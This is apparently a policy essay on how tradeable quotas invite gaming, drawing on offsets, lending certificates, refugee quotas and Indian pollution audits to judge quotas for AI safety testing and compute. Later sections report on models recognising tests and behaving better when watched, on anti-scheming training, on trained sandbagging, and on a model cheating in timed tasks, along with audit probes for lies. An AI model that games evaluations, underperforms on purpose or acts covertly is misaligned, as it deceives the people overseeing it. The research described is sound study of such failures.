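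In January 2010 the government stopped giving credit for bulbs that suppliers posted to households that hadn't asked for them. When it extended the programme in 2011, it excluded ordinary low-energy bulbs and required suppliers to make a large share of the new savings through professionally installed insulation. By then the EU had begun to ban the sale of old-fashioned bulbs, so many households would soon have switched anyway.

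Many people did use the bulbs, and insulation still accounted for about two-thirds of the savings that the programme credited. But tighter rules cost more. A new scheme in 2013 concentrated on homes that were hard to insulate, such as those with solid walls. Later that year, as energy bills rose, the government announced that it would cut the target and let suppliers count cheap loft and cavity-wall insulation again.

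### Credits for what would have happened anyway

A carbon offset lets a company emit more by paying someone else to cut emissions. If the seller would have made the cut without the payment, total emissions go up, and nobody can directly observe whether the seller would have.

The largest such market was the Clean Development Mechanism, the United Nations scheme that supplied many of the foreign credits behind Europe's surplus of carbon permits. Developers of a wind farm in India could earn credits by showing that the project needed the money. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2021), Calel, Colmer and colleagues looked for wind farms that clearly hadn't needed it. If investors had built one wind farm without credits, a credited one that was at least as profitable would very likely have been built anyway.

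By this test, at least 52% of the credits for Indian wind farms went to projects that investors would very likely have built anyway. If a European steelworks bought 100 such credits and emitted 100 more tonnes, total emissions would rise by at least 52 tonnes on average. Every project had passed an official check, but the developers knew more about their own finances than the people who checked the projects.

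California's forest offset program compared each forest with a regional average rather than judging each owner's intentions. Landowners could earn credits straight away if their forest stored more carbon than the average, on the theory that they might otherwise cut it down to that level. But the average mixed different kinds of forest. Suppose half of a region is wet forest that naturally stores 150 tonnes an acre and half is dry forest that stores 50. The average is 100, so an owner of wet forest can claim credit for 50 tonnes an acre without doing anything, while an owner of dry forest has no reason to apply.

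An average can be accurate for a region but badly wrong for the people who choose to take part in a program. Badgley and colleagues, in *Systematic Over-Crediting in California's Forest Carbon Offsets Program* (2022), compared credited forests with others that had similar kinds of trees. They estimated that 29% of the credits they examined, worth about $410 million, were excessive. The state regulator disputed their method.

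### Lending certificates in India

The Reserve Bank of India requires most large banks to make at least 40% of their loans to "priority" borrowers, including farmers and small businesses. Within that total, it sets separate minimums for groups such as small farmers and very small firms. Since 2016, a bank that falls short has been able to buy certificates from one that has exceeded its minimum. The seller keeps the loan and the risk that the borrower won't repay, and the certificate expires at the end of the financial year.

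Banks traded certificates for about 6.6 trillion rupees of lending in 2021–22. There are four kinds of certificate, and their prices differ. Certificates for small farmers have cost around 2% of the loan in some years, while general ones have cost well under 1%. A bank that lends 100,000 rupees to a small farmer can therefore earn about 2,000 rupees by selling the certificate. If all priority loans had counted equally, buyers would have had no reason to pay extra for small-farmer certificates, and probably would have bought certificates for larger and safer loans.

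Even so, the scheme doesn't require the seller to show that it wouldn't have made a loan anyway. A rural bank that has always lent to small farmers can therefore sell certificates for its usual loans. The price of certificates gives it a reason to lend more, but doesn't measure how much more it has lent. Each group also still contains easy cases. For example, a farm loan secured by the borrower's gold jewellery is safe for the bank, but inspectors may struggle to find out whether the money went into farming.

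The central bank has tried to correct one kind of selection by weighting loans by district. In 2020 it announced that new priority lending would count at 125% in districts where such lending was low and at 90% where it was already high. At the higher weight, 80 rupees of lending counts as 100 toward the target. The weights favour neglected districts, but a bank may still choose the most prosperous borrowers in them.

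### Refugee quotas

The legal scholar Peter Schuck proposed tradeable refugee quotas in *Refugee Burden-Sharing* (1997). Each participating country would have to protect a share of the world's refugees based on its capacity, but could pay another country to take some of its share. Schuck hoped this would persuade more governments to take part, because those facing strong opposition to refugees could contribute money instead.

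A government could meet a refugee quota by choosing the easy cases. A young engineer who speaks the local language will probably cost it less than an elderly person who needs years of medical care, but each counts as one refugee. A rich country could admit the engineers and pay a poorer one to take the rest. The receiving government would have an incentive to spend as little as possible on the refugees it took, and the paying government would have little reason to object, because its quota would be met. The philosopher Michael Sandel also objects that a market in refugee quotas would lead governments to see refugees as burdens to unload or as a source of income.

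Schuck answered by comparing the scheme with what refugees get now. Most already live in poorer countries near the ones they fled, often with little help from richer countries, so he thought a paid system that protected more people would be an improvement. He also expected countries that received refugees to meet basic standards of protection, so the scheme depends on inspection, much as credits for insulation do.

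Jesús Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Hillel Rapoport, who proposed a similar scheme in *Tradable Immigration Quotas* (2014), would add a central system to match refugees with countries. Refugees would rank the countries they wanted to live in, and countries would rank the kinds of refugees they preferred. This would treat refugees less like interchangeable units, but it would also give governments an official way to express a preference for easy cases, and refugees whom no country ranked highly would still need somewhere to go.

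Quotas without trading don't prevent selection either. In 2015 the EU agreed to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Slovakia said it would prefer Christians, several governments took almost nobody, and only about 35,000 people moved. Newer EU rules let governments pay instead of accepting people, with a reference amount of €20,000 per person. The price is fixed rather than set by a market, but because it is the same for everyone, governments are still most tempted to pay to avoid the difficult cases.

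### What made selection better or worse

Choosing easy cases over hard ones did the most damage where hard cases had the most to gain. If an organisation replaces *n* hard cases with easy ones, the loss is n(h − e), where *h* and *e* are the benefits to a hard case and an easy one. In job training, *h* and *e* were often about equal, so the loss was small. Surgeons, however, turned away patients who badly needed care. With offsets, *e* could be zero because the seller had done nothing new.

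How targets were gamed also depended on who could refuse a case. Surgeons could decline a planned operation, but ambulance services had to answer every call, so services that wanted to improve their figures had to reclassify calls or alter times. Taking away the power to choose cases therefore prevents gaming only if someone else also controls the records. The job-training centres decided both whom to enrol and when to count them.

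Extra credit for hard cases helped, within limits. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke found that when the job-training programme increased the reward for enrolling people from particular groups, caseworkers enrolled more of them, including some with weaker prospects. But caseworkers could still look for the easiest people within each group. A regulator can give extra credit only for difficulty it can see, and the person choosing the cases can usually see more. An AI developer could use that extra knowledge to test selectively.

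Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one worker, who earns a bonus for it, and the rest to another worker on a fixed wage. The bonus then can't draw the second worker's time away. Splitting the work is difficult when the same person has to do both parts, as a surgeon must both choose and treat patients. It also doesn't stop an organisation from moving staff or money towards the rewarded job.

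The organisers of a scheme need a way to detect gaming. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing a measure with the real goal before and after the measure is rewarded. If centres with high employment rates used to produce the largest gains in earnings, but that link weakens once centres are paid for those rates, the centres are probably gaming them. Courty and Marschke found signs of this in data from a public organisation.

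The test needs an independent measure of the real goal, which can be expensive even for a goal as concrete as earnings. The experiment at 16 job-training centres took seven years and cost about $21 million by one estimate. Nobody has an equivalent measure for catastrophic risk from AI, so the number of completed safety tests could rise for years without a regulator learning whether the models had become safer.

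## Whether counting safety evaluations would make models safer

Safety evaluations have no natural unit, so a government that required a minimum amount of testing would have to choose one. It could count tests, staff hours, compute, or days of access for outside evaluators. All four are fairly easy to record, but each leaves out something that affects whether testing finds problems.

| Unit | What the count shows | What it misses |
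|---|---|---|
| Tests run | How many tests the developer completed | How hard they are, whether they work and how much they overlap |
| Staff hours | How long people worked | How skilled they are and what they looked for |
| Compute | How much the tested model ran | The work people do, and whether repeated runs add anything |
| Days of outside access | How long outsiders could look | What they could see, ask and publish |

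Compute is the easiest of these to measure and probably the worst guide to an evaluation's value. Suppose researchers test whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work by comparing 100 people who use it with 100 who don't. If each user exchanges 200,000 tokens with a model of a trillion parameters, the model performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take one fast chip about 28 hours. At $3 an hour, the compute would cost less than $100, while the whole study might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The developer could use as much compute by running a set of 10,000 short multiple-choice questions eight times.

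Counting staff hours would give that study more credit. But an hour would count the same whether an experienced virologist or a recent graduate worked it, and a company that automated its tests would appear to be doing less.

The number of days of access is a poor measure of what outsiders can do with the time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could look into only seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A developer could restrict outsiders' testing of a new model in the same way and still report six days of access.

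### What the rules require now

The EU's code of practice and the state laws in California and Illinois contain several numbers, but none is a minimum number of tests.

| Rule | Number | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 20 business days | An example of enough time for most evaluations |
| EU code | Five random samples | Inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| EU code | Every six months | Updated reports on a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
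| California and Illinois | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Illinois | Once a year from 2028 | An independent audit of compliance |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must analyse: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Signatories must evaluate the model for each risk with at least "state-of-the-art" methods. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already found safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

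The five samples go into a report for the EU's AI Office, so that officials can see what the model did. If something went wrong in 5% of the runs, five random samples would have only a 23% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office can ask for more, and 50 samples would have a 92% chance.

Qualified evaluators may be scarce. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years. If evaluating each of the four risks took 20 business days per model, 100 models would keep about 36 specialist teams busy for a year.

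California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also requires summaries about internal use, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030. A California Assembly analysis says the 2030 start date would have given the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

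*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law sets no minimum standard for a developer's commitments, and that a company could comply while in effect announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds that the Illinois law uses the same basic template as California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act. The main addition is the yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as unique among the three states.

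Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following the developer's own published safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, so a developer whose framework promised only simple tests could pass the audit by running them.

### Choosing 50 tests out of 100

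Suppose a regulator approves 100 tests. Eighty are easy and cost $10,000 each, while 20 are hard and cost $500,000 each. A developer that must run any 50 can choose only easy ones and spend $500,000 in total.

If the regulator instead draws 50 tests at random, the developer gets about 10 hard ones and 40 easy ones, and running them all costs about $5.4 million. The draw would nearly always include between 6 and 14 hard tests, so the cost would be between $3.4 million and $7.4 million. Running all 100 tests would cost $10.8 million.

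Suppose the model has a dangerous ability that only one of the hard tests would reveal. The developer that chooses easy tests never finds it, but if the tests are drawn at random, there is a 50% chance of finding it. If either of two hard tests would reveal it, that chance rises to about 75%.

Developers may avoid hard tests because of the possible results as well as the price. If a hard test has a 10% chance of a bad result that would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, the developer expects to lose $5 million by running it. That is ten times the price of the test, so developers would still have a reason to avoid hard tests if the government paid for them. Some developers run expensive tests anyway, because they want to know what their models can do and because releasing a dangerous model could cost them much more than a delay.

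A random draw also covers only dangers that someone has already thought to test for. The EU code therefore requires open-ended testing as well, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. Such testing is hard to count because the evaluators don't know in advance how many things they will try.

### When developers can sell their surplus tests

If the quota were 50 tests of the developer's choice, trading would make little difference, because every developer has 80 easy tests of its own to choose from. Trading matters when the rules would otherwise force developers to run hard tests.

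Suppose the quota is 90 tests. Without trading, a developer runs all 80 easy tests and 10 hard ones, for a total of $5.8 million. With trading, a company that has several small models could run the 80 easy tests on each and sell its surplus certificates. Competition between such sellers would push the price of a certificate towards $10,000. The developer could then run the 80 easy tests, buy ten certificates and run no hard tests, spending about $0.9 million in total. Other companies wouldn't run hard tests to sell the certificates either, because a hard test costs $500,000 and its certificate would sell for only about $10,000.

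Trading would undo the random draw in the same way if a developer could buy certificates instead of running the hard tests it had drawn. The regulator could require separate certificates for hard tests, as India's central bank does for loans to small farmers. The price of those certificates would then rise towards $500,000, and somebody would supply them. But the seller would have run the hard test on its own model, not the buyer's.

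### What a test of one model reveals about another

We can learn something about one company's model from a test of another's, since developers train their models on similar text and use similar designs. How much we learn depends on how often the two models share a dangerous ability.

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of having the ability, and a test detects it in 80% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the first model passes, its chance of having the ability falls to 2.2%. The table shows the resulting chance for the second model.

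| If the first model has the ability, how likely the second is to have it | Chance for the second after the first passes |
|---|---|
| 10% (no connection) | 10% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 2.2% |

Testing one model is a good substitute for testing another only when the two are nearly the same, such as slightly different versions of one model. Models from different companies are rarely that similar, particularly in their safeguards.

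The EU code lets a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment under strict conditions. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't add to the risk. The developer must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, allow for uncertainty in the comparison, and know the earlier model well. The code assumes the developer knows a model well if it built it. For a rival's model, the code assumes this only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. If the earlier model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another model to compare with or complete the assessment it skipped.

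Companies rarely show one another the parameters of their best models, so this exemption will mostly apply to a company's own models. A market in test certificates would have none of these conditions. But the code also lets a developer use low benchmark scores to justify fewer tests, which gives it a reason not to try very hard to get high ones.

### Work that developers could trade

Once one company has built a test, others can run it on their own models without building it again. Suppose a hard test costs $400,000 to build and $100,000 to run on one model. If ten developers each build and run their own version, they spend $5 million in total. If one builds it and all ten run it, they spend $1.4 million and every model still gets tested.

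A government could therefore let developers trade an obligation to build tests, while requiring each of them to run tests on its own models. Developers could also trade obligations to find faults in existing tests, or to build simulated computer networks for cyberattack tests. The EU code already recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, though it doesn't create a market for them.

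A company would know the answers to a test it had built, so a good result for its own model would be less convincing. It could use someone else's test instead. Tests also become less useful if developers can train on them, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues want the government to keep some of its benchmarks private. Someone would have to judge what each new test was worth, because a market that gave one credit per test would again reward the cheapest tests. Companies already build many tests for their own use, so some credits would pay for work they would have done anyway.

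### Selected scores and faulty tests

Companies already select favourable results when public rankings give them a reason to. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

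Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every version is equally good. If luck makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above their true level on average. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer rather than how dangerous a model is, but a developer could select safety results in the same way. The EU code addresses this by requiring developers to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks.

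A widely used test can also have serious faults that take years to find. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a long time one of the main measures of how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. In September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

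The audited problems were not a random sample, but the faulty ones alone make up about 16% of the whole set. These faults make models look worse than they are. Models can also look better than they are on problems they have seen before. A developer could have run all 500 problems and met a quota without learning how good its model was.

Even sound tests need scoring rules, and the choice of rules can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and warned that the results were not robust.

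| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 20% | 50% |

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If a tester counts cheating as failure, the model's time horizon is four hours. If the tester leaves out the runs with cheating, it is eight hours, because honest successes and failures are equal at that length. If cheating counts as success, it is 16 hours. A developer that wanted to avoid extra duties would prefer to count cheating as failure, while one advertising its model would prefer to count it as success.

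### Models that recognise tests

A test's result also depends on whether the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

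Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the models often noted in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and experiments showed that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

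Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error that arises when models behave better in tests they recognise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 60% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of about 2%. The margin of error would be about ±0.9 percentage points with 1,000 tests and ±0.09 with 100,000. A quota a hundred times as large would give the regulator a much more precise figure, but it would still be less than half the true rate.

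Models can also perform below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. A little training on the task brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Because the first team trained the models to underperform, the experiment does not show how often sandbagging happens without such training.

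Lifland and colleagues are more optimistic. They think evaluators could probably detect a model deliberately underperforming at AI research by training it further on research tasks, and by having automated auditors check whether the company had trained it to do badly. Both methods need much more access than asking a model questions, so a hundred more tests through an ordinary customer account would not replace them.

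### How access, data and compute substitute for one another

Goyal and colleagues measured how far one kind of resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to audit models. They varied the size of the probe, how many queries it could use and how much of the audited model it could see, then checked which combinations produced equally good audits.

If Q is the quality of an audit, *a* is the level of access and *n* is the number of queries, a small increase in access is worth this many queries:

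−Δn / Δa = (∂Q/∂a) / (∂Q/∂n).

The numerator on the right measures how much the audit improves with additional access, and the denominator measures how much it improves with additional queries. If additional queries don't improve the audit, the denominator is zero, and no number of them can make up for missing access.

The first task was to estimate the average difference in how a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that make yes-or-no predictions and let the probe use between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, using more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference between the groups' averages is visible in the model's answers, so the main problem is collecting enough answers.

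In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a model's answer with its answer to a different input. When the probe received only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. Access to the model's raw score raised the average result by 0.08 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, and access to the model's inner layers raised it by roughly another 0.11. More queries helped once the probe had access to more than the answer, but going beyond about 100 added little.

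The third task was to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. On average, a probe given 3,000 replies but none of the model's inner layers scored 0.90. A probe given 100 replies and one inner layer scored 0.92, and one given 3,000 replies and one inner layer scored 0.98. Adding more layers improved the score very little.

A regulator who relied on the third task to treat one inner layer as worth about 30 times as many replies would be wrong about the other two tasks. In the second, an auditor given 30 times as many yes-or-no answers would still be guessing. In the first, the auditor would get little from the inner layer and would do better with more queries.

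The rate also depends on the model. When the probe was given only the text of replies, it scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma model and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. More replies could make up for missing inner layers on the Mistral model, but not on average across the four models.

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. Those with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned to detect and 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more replies often slightly lowered the score on other kinds, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. If regulators gave auditors credit for each reply they examined, an auditor could earn more credit while getting worse at detecting unfamiliar lies.

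These figures are not ready for use in a law. The first two tasks involved very small models, and the researchers knew the correct answers, which a real auditor would not. Other kinds of probe might do better with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also use "compute" to mean the size of the probe, not the compute a developer uses to run its model during testing. The finding that the best mix of resources depends on the task is more likely to hold for larger models, because different tasks depend on information in different parts of those models too.

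Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and compute needed for each kind of audit. The EU code partly does this by requiring developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time, compute and staff for the risk and the method, but it mostly doesn't specify how much is adequate. This avoids setting a false exchange rate between these resources, though developers and regulators may disagree about what is enough, and the duty isn't measured in a standard unit that one developer could sell to another.

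## Whether the numbers can be checked

A regulator that rationed compute or required safety testing would depend on figures that mostly come from the companies it regulates. It would need its own way to measure compute, and auditors with a reason to report what they find. Compute is easier to measure than testing, though no government appears to meter it yet.

### From a cloud bill to a count of FLOP

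Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these records, together with basic data on how customers use the hardware, could show how much compute a customer has used. Cloud companies could probably also learn to tell a large training run from inference without reading the customer's code or data.

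If a customer rents *N* chips for *t* seconds, each chip can do at most *R* operations a second, and the customer's software achieves a fraction *u* of that, the total compute is

C = N × t × R × u.

The rental bill shows the number of chips (*N*) and the rental time (*t*), and the manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed (*R*), but utilization (*u*) depends on how well the software keeps the chips busy. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The developer has used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if *u* is 0.3, and 5.2 × 10²⁵ if *u* is 0.5. At a hypothetical permit price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need $31 million of permits in the first case and $52 million in the second, although the rental bill is the same.

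The regulator could avoid this problem by charging for chip-hours, however well the developer used them. But it would then charge for inference too, unless it exempted it. An exemption would give developers a reason to disguise training as inference, and Heim and colleagues say that researchers still need to find evasion-resistant ways to classify workloads.

Each cloud company also sees only its own part of a customer's work. A developer that used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of three companies would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶, but none of the three would know unless someone combined their records. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so a regulator has no outside supplier's bills to read. Heim and colleagues would give such companies the same duties as cloud companies, but a company's report on itself is a weaker check than a supplier's report on a customer.

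Cloud records would be much less useful for enforcing a testing quota. Heim and colleagues say that, without seeing a customer's code and data, a cloud company can't currently verify whether the customer ran a particular evaluation.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models.

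### Registers, inspections and new hardware

The AI Futures Project would track the chips themselves. As Astral Codex Ten describes its plan, chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and have to prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop the chips from running at any time.

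Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also register and accept inspections. It guesses that the scheme would raise chip prices by a few per cent. But a register shows only where the chips are, not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes several ways to learn more about what chips are doing. One is "confidential computing", which the newest chips already offer. It lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code on a secret model and a secret test. Each learns only the result, so the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't train on the test. The board warns that this might not withstand an attack by a powerful government.

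Inspectors could also attach tamper-detecting meters to existing hardware. These would record how much power each chip uses and how much data it exchanges with other chips, but couldn't show what it was calculating. A future chip might be able to certify almost anything about its own work. The most optimistic estimate is that a version good enough for rival governments to rely on would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic experts think it is impossible.

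| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Cloud companies keep them for their own purposes |
| Register of AI chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | Proposed |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the registered chips are there | Proposed as a routine check |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test on a secret model | Available on recent chips |
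| Added power and network meters | Energy use and communication between chips | Proposed |
| Chips that certify their own work | Potentially anything about a computation | Proposed, with experts divided |

A government that regulates its own companies needs less than this, because it can send inspectors and prosecute people who lie to them. The UN board also describes a scheme that needs no new hardware and that it considers technically feasible. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, and cloud companies would confirm the notification before providing the chips.

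### Auditors who reported what factories wanted

Even an accurate meter doesn't help much if the person reading it has a reason to lie. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Factories could choose a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

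Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for two years from 2009, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which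 kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

| System | Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Engineers' readings in the same range |
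|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, when the true figure was 56%. The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the change was due to different incentives, not just better auditors.

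Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings count for less.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed a factory's behaviour mainly when a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

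Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could keep higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked them, and checks would be a weak incentive if factories could still choose auditors known to be lenient.

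Some of this would carry over to AI. An inspector could recount chip-hours, or rerun a standard test on the same version of a model, and compare the result with the auditor's. An open-ended search for dangers is harder to check, because a second evaluator might honestly miss what the first one found. Random assignment would also be a weaker safeguard. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each would soon have worked with most of the developers.

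### A pollution market that plants obeyed

The Gujarat regulator later set up the world's first market in particulate pollution, in the industrial city of Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the market with 318 large coal-burning plants. All the plants had to install monitors that measured their emissions continuously. Of these, 162 were randomly assigned to the market and 156 stayed under the ordinary rules, which limit how concentrated a plant's smoke may be. The trial ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a break for the COVID-19 lockdown.

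Each permit allowed one kilogram of particulates and expired after four to six weeks. The regulator gave plants 80% of the permits for free, in proportion to the size of their boilers and heaters, and auctioned the rest. It first capped total emissions at 280 tons a month, assuming that plants ran at full capacity and emitted as much as the old rules allowed. The monitors soon showed that this cap was too high, and the regulator lowered it in steps to 170 tons.

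Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. The figure is 97% without some extra permits that the regulator issued after the lockdown to plants that were still closed. Before the market opened, 66% of the same plants had met the ordinary limits, although meeting those limits is not quite the same as holding enough permits.

Emissions were 20 to 30% lower in the market than under the ordinary rules, depending on how gaps in the monitors' data are filled. This reduction came from the tighter cap and better compliance, not from trading itself. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading let plants spend 11% less on controlling pollution than they would have spent to reach the same total under the ordinary rules. They inferred these costs from 8,433 bids for permits, assuming that plants bid what it would cost them to cut another kilogram.

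In a research brief, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues say that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would bring benefits worth at least 25 times the costs, mostly from people living longer. According to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and the neighbouring state of Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

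In an earlier randomised trial, plants that installed the monitors polluted as much as before, because the regulator could only penalise them on the basis of samples taken in person. But under the market's rules, the monitors' readings determined how many permits a plant needed. Compute meters would probably make as little difference as the monitors did in the trial if the regulator couldn't use their readings to impose fines.

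The rules also discouraged plants from switching off their monitors. When data was missing, the regulator assumed high emissions, and it raised its estimate as the share of missing data grew. A compute regulator could similarly assume that chips with missing records had been training at full speed.

Conditions in Surat were unusually favourable. The researchers had worked with the regulator for a decade, helped design the market and sat on the committee that supervised it. The plants were close together, so it mattered little which of them polluted. No plant could hold more than 3% of the permits unless its free allocation was large. With a flat limit of 3%, at least 34 holders would be needed for all the permits to be used, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than that.

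### When cheating pays

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

q × F > G,

where *q* is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by cheating.

In Surat, this condition was easy to meet. The fine was 200 rupees for each kilogram without a permit, and permits cost between 5 and 16 rupees. Cheating was therefore unprofitable if the chance of being caught was above 2.5% when permits were cheapest, or 8% when they were most expensive. In the first trading period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456. It paid a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. Plants had to pay a deposit in advance, and the regulator could deduct fines from it.

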